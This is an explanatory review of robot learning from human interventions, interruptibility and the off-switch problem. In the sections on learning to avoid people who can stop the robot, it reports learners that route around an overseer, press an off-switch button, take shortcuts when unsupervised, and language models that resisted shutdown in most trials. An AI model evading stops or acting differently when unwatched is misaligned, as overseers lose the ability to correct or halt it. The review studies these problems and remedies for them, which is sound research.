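$$V^* - V^{\text{RLIF}} \le \min\{V^* - V^{\text{ref}},\; V^* - V^{\text{exp}}\} + \frac{\delta\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

Here $V^*$ is the value of the best policy, $V^{\text{ref}}$ the value of the policy behind the teacher's judgement, and $V^{\text{exp}}$ the value of the teacher's own behaviour. $\epsilon$, between 0 and 1, measures how often the robot's actions differ from theirs. The limit for a robot that copies takeovers contains only $V^{\text{exp}}$, so a clumsy teacher holds it back, while RLIF's limit depends on the better of the teacher's skill and judgement. However, at γ = 0.99 the last term is $100\,\delta\epsilon$, so if the teacher lets small errors pass, the robot could fall well short of the best policy.

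The simulations fit this analysis. In one task, making a two-legged figure walk, RLIF could learn from an unskilled teacher as long as the teacher judged well when to step in. Scores were scaled so that a reference expert gets 100. With a teacher whose own walking scored about 20, RLIF reached 103, while HG-DAgger, an established method that trains the robot to copy takeovers, reached 12. RLIF scored only 19 when the same teacher stepped in at random moments, and 34 when the teacher's judgement came from a poor policy.

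Luo and colleagues also trained a physical arm with a human operator, who took over by touching a 3D mouse. The arm started from five imperfect demonstrations and learned in about 20 minutes to fit a peg into a hole with a 1.5-millimetre tolerance. It succeeded in all 20 test trials. It also learned to unfold a cloth with 95% success.

### Avoiding stops without doing the task

The highest return a robot can get from RLIF's rewards is 0. A robot that holds the cup perfectly still will also get 0, unless its owner intervenes because it is too slow. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) analyses this problem for the simplest kind of intervention, an emergency stop.

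They describe a policy by $d(s,a)$, the share of its time the robot spends taking action $a$ in state $s$, with later steps weighted less. If $\phi(s,a)$ is the probability that the teacher stops the robot there, the *intervention functional* is the average

$$\mathcal{I}(d) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d}\left[\phi(s,a)\right]$$

Suppose the robot spends 5% of its time swinging cups over the kettle. If the owner stops it in 80% of those moments and never objects to anything else, the functional is 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04.

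A robot that only tries to avoid stops may settle on any policy that makes this number as small as possible. Geometrically, the possible distributions $d$ form a many-sided solid, and the ones with the fewest stops form a face of it, which may be a single corner or a large surface. Pronovost and colleagues measure how informative a teacher's stops are by the largest gap in task reward between two points on that face:

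$$\sup_{d,\,d' \in \mathcal{D}_{\min}} \sum_{s,a} \left[d(s,a) - d'(s,a)\right] r^*(s,a)$$

$\mathcal{D}_{\min}$ is the face and $r^*$ is the true task reward, which the robot doesn't know. A smaller gap means more informative stops. If the owner stops every action except the best one, only one policy is left and the gap is zero. If she stops the robot only over the kettle, delivering cups and standing still both avoid her stops, so the gap is the full value of the task.

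The researchers demonstrated this with Lunar Lander, a standard simulated task in which a spacecraft must land gently. Their teacher stopped the craft only when it was descending too fast near the ground. With RLIF, the craft learned to stay away from the ground so that it wouldn't be stopped. In a simulated running task, a robot trained with RLIF bounced up and down while moving forward slowly.

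Their own method, Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT), needs a second source of information about the task. It starts from a *prior policy*, $\pi_0$, which usually comes from imitating demonstrations, and maximises

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \Big(-\phi(s_t,a_t) - \omega\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(s_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(s_t)\big]\Big)\right]$$

The first term penalises stops. The second penalises departures from the prior policy, using $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ to measure how much the two policies' action probabilities differ. With a small weight $\omega$, such as 0.001, the robot puts avoiding stops first and uses the prior policy to choose between the remaining options.

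As $\omega$ approaches zero, RIFT behaves as though each permitted action earned a reward of $\log \pi_0(a \mid s)$. If demonstrations have taught the robot to move towards the shelf 80% of the time and hover 20% of the time, moving earns about −0.22 per step and hovering about −1.61. Under RLIF both earn 0, so the reward does not favour moving towards the shelf over hovering.

Pronovost and colleagues prove that the best policy under this objective causes fewer stops than the prior policy, unless the prior already causes as few as possible. The proof does not guarantee that the best policy succeeds more often. They also show that no rule for choosing among the remaining policies can suit every task, so the prior has to contain information that the stops lack. When they deliberately used a prior that had learned only from stops and succeeded nearly half the time, RIFT hardly improved on it.

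### Delayed and mistaken stops

People don't stop a robot at exactly the right moment, so the researchers also delayed the stops in the lander task. With immediate stops, RLIF landed successfully 62% of the time and RIFT 99%. When every stop came 32 steps late, RLIF's success rate fell to 1% and RIFT's stayed at 99%.

RIFT also worked well when the teacher missed stops. It succeeded 95% of the time even when the teacher overlooked 99% of the steps that called for one, compared with 20% for RLIF. Unjustified stops did more damage because each one ended the attempt, so the craft never reached the steps that would have followed. When such stops interrupted about 80% of otherwise good attempts, RIFT succeeded 92% of the time and RLIF 47%. At 99%, the rates were 61% and 59%.

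The teachers in these tests were all simulated, and most relied on an expert policy trained with the true task reward. Their delays were fixed and their errors were random. An owner is more likely to make the same mistake repeatedly, for example by stopping the arm whenever it passes near the cat, and a robot could mistake that for a rule. Training runs also lasted 2.5 million steps. At ten actions a second, the speed of Luo and colleagues' physical arm, a person would have to watch each run for nearly 70 hours.

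The common practice of assigning zero value to whatever follows an episode can also make a robot avoid stops too strongly, if its software records a stop as the end of an episode. Pronovost and colleagues tested this with no penalty for stops at all, and the lander still learned to avoid them while its success rate collapsed. They recommend ending the attempt but still counting the estimated value of the state where the stop happened. (Whether a robot would go further and resist the person stopping it is a separate question.)

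### What makes people step in?

RLIF assumes that people intervene in response to bad actions. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption with eight people who supervised a simulated robot on three manipulation tasks, in 24 training runs. The researchers trained a separate policy on each task to estimate how good each state and action was.

By these estimates, the robot's actions were about equally good whether or not people stepped in. What differed was its recent progress, measured as

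$$V^*(s_t) - V^*(s_{t-k})$$

where $V^*$ is the estimated value of a state and $k$ is a number of steps. People tended to take over when this value had levelled off or fallen.

This is a problem for a method that blames the last action before a takeover. If the robot gripped a cup badly and then spent several seconds failing to lift it, the bad grip was the mistake, not the final attempt to lift. Such a takeover resembles a delayed stop, which RLIF handled poorly in the lander tests. Teegavarapu and colleagues also found that people's corrections were often worse than the trained policy's actions. People sometimes used a different strategy from the one the robot eventually learned, such as grasping an object from the other side.

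The researchers then built a simulated teacher that steps in when progress stalls. It ranked six learning methods in the same order as real people did, while a teacher based on RLIF's model matched people's ranking less closely. This supports the idea that people step in when progress stalls, though the evidence comes from only eight people and six methods.

*Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* uses timing in another way, with 876 corrections from 120 people. It tries two assumptions about how the person sees the robot's behaviour before stepping in. In the first, the behaviour gets steadily worse, so each state is better than the next. In the second, it improves to a peak and then declines, and the algorithm has to estimate when the peak occurred. Either assumption yields many comparisons from a single correction. More comparisons come from assuming that the person's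 corrected path is better than the path the robot had planned.

Comparisons from before the intervention were good for predicting when a person would correct the robot, and those from afterwards were better for working out the person's goal. Combining them worked well for both, even for people whose corrections were not in the training data. So when the owner grabs the arm and which way she moves it seem to carry different information. The study tested these two predictions but did not train a robot to act on them.

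### Takeovers on physical robots

Much of the 2026 work on physical robots builds on HIL-SERL, a 2024 method from Jianlan Luo, Sergey Levine and two colleagues. Luo and Levine also worked on RLIF. In HIL-SERL, the robot starts with some demonstrations and then practises while an operator watches and takes over when it goes wrong. It learns from the demonstrations, the takeovers and its own attempts together, and is rewarded for completing the task. HIL-SERL doesn't penalise the robot for needing help or directly train it to copy the operator.

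With a reward for success, the lander no longer benefits from hovering, because hovering earns nothing. But the reward creates a different problem when a person rescues a failing attempt. Suppose the robot makes a mistake, the operator takes over, and the task succeeds ten steps after the mistake. With a discount factor of 0.98, the mistake appears to have a return of $0.98^{10}$, about 0.82, even though the operator earned the reward.

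Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, try to remove this undeserved credit. Their method, PACT, uses 20 demonstrations to train a model that estimates how much of the task is done. If estimated progress drops noticeably before a takeover, PACT marks that stretch as bad. It then compares the estimated value of the robot's action at the moment of takeover with that of the operator's:

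$$A_{\text{cf}} = \max\left(Q(s, a_{\text{robot}}) - Q(s, a_{\text{human}}),\, 0\right)$$

If the robot's action has an estimated value of 0.8 and the operator's has 0.6, PACT subtracts the full difference of 0.2 from the value it is learning for the last action in the bad stretch. It subtracts only about 0.01 for the first action, because early actions are less likely to have caused the takeover. If the estimates already favour the operator's action, it subtracts nothing. PACT also treats each takeover as a preference for the operator's action, and moves the policy towards that action and away from the robot's.

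Liu and colleagues tested PACT on a six-jointed arm with five tasks, such as pressing a toaster handle and moving a part from one peg to another. The average success rate rose from 58.0% with HIL-SERL to 82.5% with PACT, and the rate on the hardest task rose from 10.0% to 62.5%. Operators controlled the robot for 32.3% of the steps, down from 47.1%. That is still a lot of human effort, which is one reason other groups train models to handle some of the interventions.

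### When copying the rescue goes wrong

When an operator takes over a humanoid robot to rescue it, the hesitation that makes the rescue risky to copy tends to come at the start. In the system *ROVE* describes, the operator wears a headset and motion-capture equipment and tries to match the robot's pose before taking control, but even skilled operators need time to adjust. *ROVE* therefore treats a takeover as data of mixed quality and separates the adjustment period from the recovery that follows.

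The method gives the robot a reward of −1 at most steps and −500 at the end of the adjustment period. It then learns the value of each state, giving more weight to better-than-expected outcomes so that clumsy rescues don't lead it to undervalue recoverable states. It labels the 30% of action sequences with the highest estimated advantage as good and trains the policy to favour them, whether they came from the robot or the operator.

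Over three rounds of practice, success rose from 45.0% to 80.0% at erasing a whiteboard and from 56.7% to 86.7% at putting bread in a toaster. HG-DAgger, which copied every takeover, did worse on both tasks than the policy trained only on the original demonstrations.

The timing of the penalty may matter too. In a version of ROVE that looked further ahead, the robot erased the whiteboard in 65% of trials when the penalty came after the adjustment, and in 50% when it came at the start of the takeover. This is weak evidence, because with 20 trials each the difference is only three successes.

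A takeover can also be smooth and still be a poor example. An owner who sees a cup about to hit the kettle may simply lift the arm out of the way, without moving it closer to the shelf. Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, tested such takeovers on a physical arm that had to pick up and move a sandbag. Their method, OHP-RL, again treats the human action as preferable to the robot's. It adds a gate, $\beta(s)$, which controls how strongly the preference affects the policy in each state. The target for the gate is

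$$\beta_{\text{target}}(s) = \sigma\big(Q(s, a_{\text{human}}) - Q(s, a_{\text{robot}})\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $a_{\text{robot}}$ is what the robot would do now, not what it did when the operator stepped in. If the two actions look equally good, the target is 0.5, and it falls further as the robot improves on the operator. The algorithm also pushes the gate towards 0 during ordinary practice, so that preferences have little effect where nobody intervened.

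When takeovers moved the arm back towards its intended path, OHP-RL succeeded 68% of the time and SILRI, which keeps the policy close to an imitation of the takeovers, succeeded 66% of the time. When takeovers only moved the arm to safety, OHP-RL's success rate fell to 52% and SILRI's to 30%, so performance dropped less with preferences than with imitation. OHP-RL also needed the reward for success. On an easier task, pressing a bell, it succeeded every time with that reward and 34% of the time when only preferences guided the policy.

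### Penalise the lead-up, copy the rescue, or both?

*Res-HIL* (Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues, 2026) uses both signals and tests the effect of removing each one. The robot keeps a fixed policy learned from 20 demonstrations and learns a correction to add to it. If the fixed policy would move the arm two centimetres to the left and the operator moves it three, the target correction is one more centimetre to the left.

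Res-HIL also penalises the three actions before a takeover by 0.05, 0.03 and 0.018, with the largest penalty for the most recent. It applies these penalties for only the first two takeovers in an attempt, so they total at most about 0.2. The reward for success is 10, so the penalties can't easily make avoiding the task better than attempting it.

On an easy peg-insertion task, the full method reached 100% success in eight minutes. Without the penalties, it reached 92% after 30 minutes and kept needing help, and without the imitation it reached only 20%. Imitation was more important than the penalties here, probably because a penalty doesn't show a robot how to line up a peg. But the comparison covers one easy task with a simple arm, where human takeovers are likely to be good examples, and plain imitation was harmful on ROVE's humanoid.

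Three of these groups compared their methods with HIL-SERL:

| Method | Use of the takeover | Tasks | HIL-SERL, average success | New method, average success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACT | lowers the value of the lead-up and prefers the human action | 5 | 58% | 83% |
| OHP-RL | prefers the human action where it still looks better | 3 | 50% | 79% |
| Res-HIL | penalises the lead-up and copies the human action | 5 | 56% | 97% |

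The rows don't show which new method is best, because the robots, tasks and training times differed. Each group also chose its own tasks and trained HIL-SERL itself. Res-HIL's lead comes mostly from two versions of a cable-routing task that HIL-SERL never solved in 45 minutes. The two methods were almost equal on both peg tasks. Neither Mo and colleagues nor Iavorskaia and colleagues report how many people did the takeovers. This matters because the operator is part of the training, and a more attentive one could make either method look better.

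A reward for success can leave out how the robot should do the task, as a fifth task in the Res-HIL experiments shows. The robot had to fit a lid into an opening by inserting one edge first. HIL-SERL got the lid in every time, but only 84% of its attempts counted as successes because it sometimes pushed the lid straight through, which could damage the parts. Res-HIL inserted the lid correctly every time.

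Teegavarapu and colleagues reverse the penalty. Q-OIL gives a bonus to the actions people take during a takeover, as a hint about what is worth trying, along with a mild push to copy them. A bonus has an obvious danger. If it is worth 0.5 and the discount factor is 0.9, the action just before the takeover gains 0.45, so the robot learns to get into trouble in order to be rescued. Q-OIL prevents this by keeping two sets of values. One counts only the task reward. The other, which guides the policy, adds the bonus for the current action but takes all later value from the first set:

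$$Q_{\text{opt}}(s,a) \leftarrow r_{\text{task}} + r_{\text{bonus}} + \gamma\, Q_{\text{task}}(s',a')$$

The bonus therefore can't spread back to the mistake. When the researchers used a single set of values instead, performance fell as they increased the bonus.

Four people then trained simulated robots on two tasks with six methods. Q-OIL did best, while RLIF and HIL-SERL failed to learn in the time available. One person trained a physical arm on three further tasks, including unbuttoning a shirt, with similar results. A two-armed robot trained with Q-OIL put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket in 50% of trials and poured coffee beans from a test tube in 70%. With a method that combined imitation of takeovers with ordinary reinforcement learning, the success rates were 0% and 30%.

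Penalizing the robot for being stopped is most misleading when stops are its only reward signal and the teacher objects to just a few dangers, or when the mistake happened well before anyone stepped in. Imitating the person who steps in is most misleading when that person is under pressure, clumsy with the controls or only moving the arm to safety. Using both can compensate for some of these weaknesses, because the penalty doesn't depend on how well the person rescues the robot, and a good rescue shows the robot what to do instead.

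A robot can learn the wrong lesson from being stopped when it did nothing wrong. Suppose it is carrying a cup to a shelf, and its owner takes hold of its arm because she wants the cup herself. Penalizing the robot would discourage a good delivery, and training it to imitate the correction would teach it to bring the cup to her instead of the shelf.

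## Will a robot learn to avoid the people who can stop it?

If a reward-maximising robot earns more when its owner doesn't intervene, it has reason to prevent her from intervening, even when she would be right to stop it. It can learn to do this without being penalised for stops, because a stopped robot misses a reward it would otherwise have earned.

Suppose the shelf is in the next room, and the robot gets a reward of 10 for putting a cup on it. The short route passes the owner's desk. Half the time she stops the robot there for the rest of the run, because her child is playing on the floor. A detour through the hall avoids the desk but reduces the reward by 2. With no discounting, a learner that counts its interrupted runs values the short route at 0.5 × 10 = 5 and the detour at 10 − 2 = 8, so it takes the detour. It would prefer the detour whenever the chance of a stop is above 20%. A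 learner whose updates ignore the interruptions values the short route at 10 and keeps using it.

If the hall is always empty, the detour is a safer route. But if the child also plays there sometimes, the detour is a problem, because nobody in the hall will stop the robot. The robot earns 8 in both cases, so it can't learn the difference from the reward.

A robot could also learn to seek interruptions. If it expects criticism at every step, it has reason to get itself stopped, just as it has reason to drop the cup. Researchers therefore look for learners that neither avoid nor seek interruptions.

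### Learning as if nobody will intervene

Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), give the example of a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 1 for carrying a box in from outside and 0.6 for sorting boxes inside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it indoors. This lowers the expected reward for fetching a box to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay inside, even though its designer wanted it to fetch boxes.

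Their remedy is to treat an interruption as a temporary change to the robot's own policy, not as an event in the world. The robot then acts according to

$$\pi_{\text{int}}(a \mid s) = \theta I(s)\,\pi_{\text{stop}}(a \mid s) + \left[1 - \theta I(s)\right]\pi(a \mid s)$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy the robot has learned, and $\pi_{\text{stop}}$ is what it does when interrupted, such as standing still. $I(s)$ measures, from 0 to 1, how strongly the situation calls for an interruption, for instance because someone has pressed a button. $\theta$ is the probability that the robot then obeys. A learner is *safely interruptible* if, despite interruptions during training, its policy approaches the one that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again.

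Q-learning can have this property without any changes, while a similar algorithm called Sarsa does not. They differ in how they value the state $s'$ that an action leads to:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s',a'_{\text{next}})$$

When the robot reaches the desk, Q-learning uses the value of the best action available there, which is 10 for carrying on to the shelf, even if the owner then makes the robot stand still. Sarsa uses the value of the action the robot takes next. Half the time the robot stands still until the run ends, which is worth 0, so the average is 5. Orseau and Armstrong fix Sarsa by drawing the next action in the formula from the robot's own policy, whatever the robot did while interrupted. Policy-gradient methods also need changes, because they learn from the returns of runs that include the interruptions.

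The guarantee for Q-learning requires the robot to keep trying every action in every state. If the owner always stopped it at the desk, it would never find out what lies beyond. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let $\theta$ start below 1 and rise slowly towards it, for example as $1 - c'/\log t$ after $t$ steps, with $c'$ between 0 and 1. With $c' = 1$, the robot would still ignore about 7% of stops after a million steps, which is probably too many for an emergency button. This is less of a problem if the owner sometimes lets the robot pass, because it can learn from those runs.

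The robot's software also has to record interruptions correctly. If it treats a stop as the end of the run, with no further reward, Q-learning will value the short route at 5 as well. If it records the action the robot proposed instead of the one it performed, carrying on will seem to fail half the time.

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extended the analysis to any system that changes a learner's actions. They show that an algorithm's response to interruptions depends on whether its estimates assume that the robot's chosen actions will go ahead. Earlier researchers had suggested that off-policy algorithms ignore interruptions and on-policy ones adapt to them, but one on-policy version of Sarsa ends up with the same policy as Q-learning, which is off-policy. Evolution strategies, which try out many policies and keep those that collect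 the most reward, don't assume that chosen actions will go ahead. They adapt fully to interruptions, and can favour both situations with less oversight and actions that don't trigger it.

A learner that ignores changes to its actions also ignores those caused by damage. A worn gripper may fail to do what the robot's policy chooses, but a learner that assumes its chosen actions are always carried out has no reason to protect the gripper.

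### When one robot learns from another's stops

An algorithm that is safely interruptible when one robot learns alone can stop being so when several learn together. In *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017) describe two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes over to brake, which slows both cars. He doesn't brake when Bob's car is close behind, for fear of a collision. Bob's car therefore learns to follow too closely, because the faster journey outweighs the small penalty for doing so. Adam's car would still brake if he took over, but he no longer dares to do it, even when there is snow on the road.

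El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that learners can avoid this bias if each observes what all the others do and learns values for combinations of actions. The learners again need enough exploration and an update like Q-learning's. Learners that see only their own actions are not safe under the same conditions, because they cannot distinguish another robot's interruptions from ordinary features of the world.

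The fix for such learners is to signal every robot when any of them has been interrupted, so that all of them can discard that step. But discarding data can itself mislead a robot. A robot that discarded every step leading into the hall would conclude that the hall was unreachable. The method avoids this because, in its model, the chance of an interruption depends on the situation and the robots' actions but not on what happens next.

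### Tests in toy worlds

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) uses small grids to test such problems. In the off-switch test, a robot loses 1 point at every step and gains 50 for reaching a goal. Its path crosses a tile where it has a 50% chance of being stopped until the run ends. It can prevent this by first stepping on a button, but that makes its path longer.

The researchers trained each of two algorithms 20 times, for a million steps per run, and dropped the worst quarter of the runs. A2C, an on-policy method, learned to press the button. Rainbow, an off-policy method based on Q-learning, ignored the interruptions, as the theory predicts, but only after the researchers changed its code to record the action the robot actually performed.

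In a second test, a supervisor was present in half the runs, and the robot could see whether the supervisor was there. Taking a shortcut to the goal brought a penalty of 30 if the supervisor was present and none otherwise. Both algorithms learned to take the shortcut when the supervisor was absent. Safe interruptibility doesn't help here, because the supervisor only penalizes the robot and never overrides its actions. An owner who punishes a robot only when she is in the room creates the same incentive.

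*PARENTING* (Frye and Feige, 2019) used the same grids to test a learner with no programmed reward. In unfamiliar surroundings, the learner asks a "parent" to choose between two actions. Later it shows the parent pairs of clips of its behaviour and asks which is better. It trains its policy directly to predict the preferred action, so it has no sum of future rewards that being stopped could reduce.

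After 50 questions, none of 100 trained learners pressed the off-switch button. In the supervisor test, Frye and Feige trained 100 learners with the supervisor present, then tested them without one. None took the shortcut, although four ran into a wall. On another grid, a conventional learner fell into the water about 2,300 times before it found the best route. The most cautious version of Parenting asked roughly 49 questions and fell in less than once on average.

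These results depend heavily on the parent, a program that gave perfect feedback and never preferred pressing the button. The supervisor test was also easier than the original because Frye and Feige's learners had no unsupervised training, whereas Leike and colleagues' learners had found out that the shortcut went unpunished when nobody was watching.

Parenting also relies on longer clips to teach the robot to look further ahead. If a real owner compared a clip that ends with a cup on the shelf to one that ends with a stopped robot, she might well choose the first without noticing that the robot had gone around her desk.

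### Newer tests on language models

More recent tests have mostly used language models, which are asked in words to stop. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models maths problems to solve. Partway through, each model was told that asking for the next problem would shut it down. Three models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, found a way to continue in 88% to 95% of trials. An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else, Grok 4 still resisted in 2% of trials.

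A team at Google DeepMind found that three leading models stopped resisting shutdown entirely when the instruction also explained how to shut down. Thorstad argues that the original results are unsurprising, since the models had a task to finish and no reason to think stopping mattered more. On this reading, the models were resolving a conflict between two instructions. All three models date from 2025, and their resistance is weak evidence about a household robot that has learned from hundreds of interrupted runs. The simulated lander that avoided the ground under RLIF is a closer parallel to that robot.

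### A stop as information

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead models a robot that aims to benefit its owner but is unsure what benefits her. The robot can act without giving her a chance to object, propose the action and wait for her response, or switch itself off.

Suppose the robot is about to carry a cup past the desk. It estimates a 60% chance that this is worth 10 to the owner and a 40% chance that it is worth −10, because the tea may be hot and the child may be on the floor. Acting at once has an expected value of 6 − 4 = 2, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits, and the owner allows the delivery only when it is good for her, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot therefore gains 4 by leaving the decision to her. In general the gain is

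$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\left[\pi_H(U)\,U\right] - \max\left\{\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0\right\}$$

where $U$ is the value of the action to the owner and $\pi_H(U)$ is the probability that she lets it go ahead. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that $\Delta$ is never negative if she always decides correctly. It is positive if the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad for her.

Real owners make mistakes. If ours decides wrongly with probability $p$, waiting is worth $6 - 10p$, which is better than acting at once only if $p$ is below 0.4. If the robot is 95% sure that the delivery is good, waiting is better only if she is wrong less than 5% of the time. In this example, the robot defers to her only if she is less likely to be wrong than it is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that robots shouldn't always defer. They give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied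 toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

When the robot's belief about $U$ follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, they show that

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}\left[\pi_H'(U)\right] - |\mu| \Pr(C)$$

$\Pr(C)$ is the chance that the owner overrules the robot's best guess, and $\pi_H'(U)$ measures how quickly she becomes more willing to allow an action as its value rises. If she pressed the switch at random, the first term would be zero and waiting could never help. The robot has the most reason to wait when it is uncertain and her decisions depend strongly on how much she values the action.

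The formula also implies that the robot has less reason to leave the switch alone as it learns more about its owner, because $\sigma^2$ shrinks. This is harmless if the robot's confidence is justified, but the owner most needs to be able to stop a robot that has confidently learned the wrong objective. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) analyses a version in which the person first communicates a preference. If the person's reasoning is limited, the robot leaves its switch alone only if it remains uncertain, so the paper warns against learning models that don't represent their own uncertainty.

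Making the robot permanently unsure isn't a solution either. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that a very uncertain robot defers so readily that it is too inefficient to be useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this inefficiency grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from.

The game also has only one round, and the robot can learn what its owner wants only from her response. A robot that could learn this another way would have less reason to keep the switch working.

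Perhaps the most basic objection is that the argument applies only to robots designed to benefit their owners. A robot that earns a reward of 10 for each cup it delivers gains nothing by waiting for permission. Thorstad thinks a robot needs less concern for people than critics suppose. He compares it to his dog, which would rather eat something it has found in the street but drops it when told to. If people ask an AI system to shut down, their request is evidence that carrying on could be dangerous, and a system that gives any weight to what they want should take that into account. Whether training reliably produces such a system is still an open question.

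### Should a robot ignore stops or learn from them?

Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designer has already given the robot the correct reward. A stop then contains no information about the task, and the robot should learn nothing from it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the robot doesn't know the objective, so a stop may be the best evidence it gets. A robot that learns from its owner's feedback doesn't know the objective either, and it would lose useful information if it learned nothing from being stopped.

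Penalising stops so that the robot learns from them, as RLIF and RIFT do, restores its original incentive to avoid being stopped. Suppose our Q-learner ignores the lost reward but receives a penalty of $c$ whenever the owner stops it. The short route is now worth $10 - 0.5c$, so the robot will choose the hall if the penalty is above 4. Again, this is good if the hall is safe, but bad if it is merely out of her sight.

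A better approach is for the robot to learn what was wrong with the action and apply that lesson whether or not anyone is watching. If it learns that it shouldn't carry hot tea near the child, the route through the hall is no better than the one past the desk when the child is in the hall. Leike and colleagues suggest a similar approach, in which a learned reward model would extend the supervisor's judgement to unsupervised situations. This depends on the robot generalizing correctly. If it learns instead that the owner dislikes cups near her desk, it will still take the detour.

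Even a robot that should be indifferent to stops may need to know about them. If its owner switches it off at two every morning, it should put down any cup it is holding beforehand. Orseau and Armstrong acknowledge that such scheduled interruptions may need a completely different solution. A robot may also need to know that it has just been interrupted. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) studied simulated drones whose neural networks keep a memory of recent observations. The drones became more likely to collide after another controller temporarily took over and then returned control. The researchers gave the networks information about the interruption, and their best design cut these collisions by 74% without making uninterrupted flights worse.

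Indifference can also make a robot less useful. Thorstad describes gridworld experiments in which Cullen and colleagues trained learners to have no preference between short and long runs, but to collect as many coins as they could in either. The learners came close to the ideal on both counts. But Thorstad objects that such a learner will choose the short run half the time even when a longer one would bring far more coins. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on how likely the robot would be to resist being stopped if it weren't trained this way.

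Designers needn't rely on the robot's incentives alone. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers put shutdown and override controls outside an AI agent's own reasoning, where the agent can't tamper with them. A household robot should have a power switch that works whatever the robot has learned. But the switch won't help an owner at her desk if the robot has learned to go through the hall, just as Adam's working brake didn't help him once he was afraid to use it.

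## Which human contacts should a robot learn from, and which should it ignore?

An owner may push her robot's arm down because she wants cups carried lower, or she may accidentally knock it down with her elbow. A robot that can't tell the two apart can make two errors. It can learn from the bump, which corrupts its estimate of what she wants and leaves her to correct it. Or it can treat a deliberate push as a disturbance and return to the old height when she lets go, so she has to push it down again on every delivery.

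Robot arms have mostly been designed not to learn from human contact. Under impedance control, the most common way of handling contact, an arm behaves as if a spring and a damper connected it to its planned path. People can push it aside safely, but it then returns to the same path. In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues argued that this wastes information, because people usually push a robot when it is doing something wrong.

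### A push as evidence about the objective

Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, give the fullest account of the method. The robot scores a path $\xi$ by adding up features, such as the path's length, its closeness to the table and how upright it keeps the cup:

$$R(\xi;\theta) = \theta \cdot \Phi(\xi)$$

$\Phi(\xi)$ lists the path's total for each feature, and $\theta$ lists how much each feature matters to the owner. The robot knows the features but has to estimate these weights. It plans the path that scores best under its current estimate, $\hat\theta$.

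When the owner pushes the arm, the robot first works out what path she seems to want. It bends its planned path, $\xi_r$, in the direction of the push, moving the neighbouring parts along with the pushed point and keeping the start and end fixed. The result is her intended path, $\xi_h$. The robot then assumes that she is more likely to push towards a path that scores well under the true weights, and that she won't move the arm further than she needs to:

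$$P(\xi_h \mid \xi_r;\theta) \propto e^{\theta\cdot\Phi(\xi_h) - \lambda\lVert \xi_h-\xi_r\rVert^2}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the cost of her effort. The robot looks for weights that make her path score as far above its own as possible, with a penalty for moving far from its earlier estimate. After some approximations, this gives a simple update:

$$\hat\theta \leftarrow \hat\theta + \alpha\left[\Phi(\xi_h) - \Phi(\xi_r)\right]$$

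Suppose the planned path scores 0.3 for closeness to the table and 0.9 for keeping the cup upright. The owner pushes the arm down and tilts it slightly, and the corrected path scores 0.7 for closeness and 0.8 for uprightness. With a step size $\alpha$ of 0.5, the weight on closeness rises by 0.2 and the weight on uprightness falls by 0.05. The robot replans at once and carries the cup lower for the rest of the trip.

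The advantage of learning weights over just keeping the bent path is that the robot can apply a correction elsewhere. If someone pushes it closer to one table, it will also move closer to a second one. In a simulation by Losey and colleagues, a robot that learned weights kept away from a laptop by itself after four corrections, while one that only bent its path made small local changes each time.

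The researchers tested the method with ten people and a seven-jointed arm that carried a cup. At first the arm tilted the cup, held it too high or passed over a laptop. Compared with impedance control, learning significantly reduced the force people used, the time they spent pushing and the remaining error. On a seven-point scale, people rated the robot's understanding of what they wanted at 5.1 with learning and 1.7 without. They didn't find the learning robot any more predictable, and one participant said it seemed to "fall into another mode" after a hard enough push.

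All the contact in this study was supposed to be corrective, because the researchers showed participants the motion they wanted and told them to correct the robot. The results show the downside of ignoring real corrections, but not what happens when somebody's elbow hits the arm. The update would raise the weight on closeness by 0.2 for that bump, just as it would for the owner's push.

### Changing one weight at a time

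Even a deliberate push can teach the robot something the owner didn't intend. In the example above, she wanted the cup lower, but her push also taught the robot to care slightly less about spilling. This is likely to happen often because arms with many joints are hard to push in exactly one way.

Losey and colleagues therefore tried a stricter rule, which updates only the weight of the feature that changed most. Closeness changed by 0.4 and uprightness by 0.1, so the robot would raise only the weight on closeness. The owner can still correct the tilt later with another push. Comparing the changes makes sense only if the designer has put the features on comparable scales, as the researchers did.

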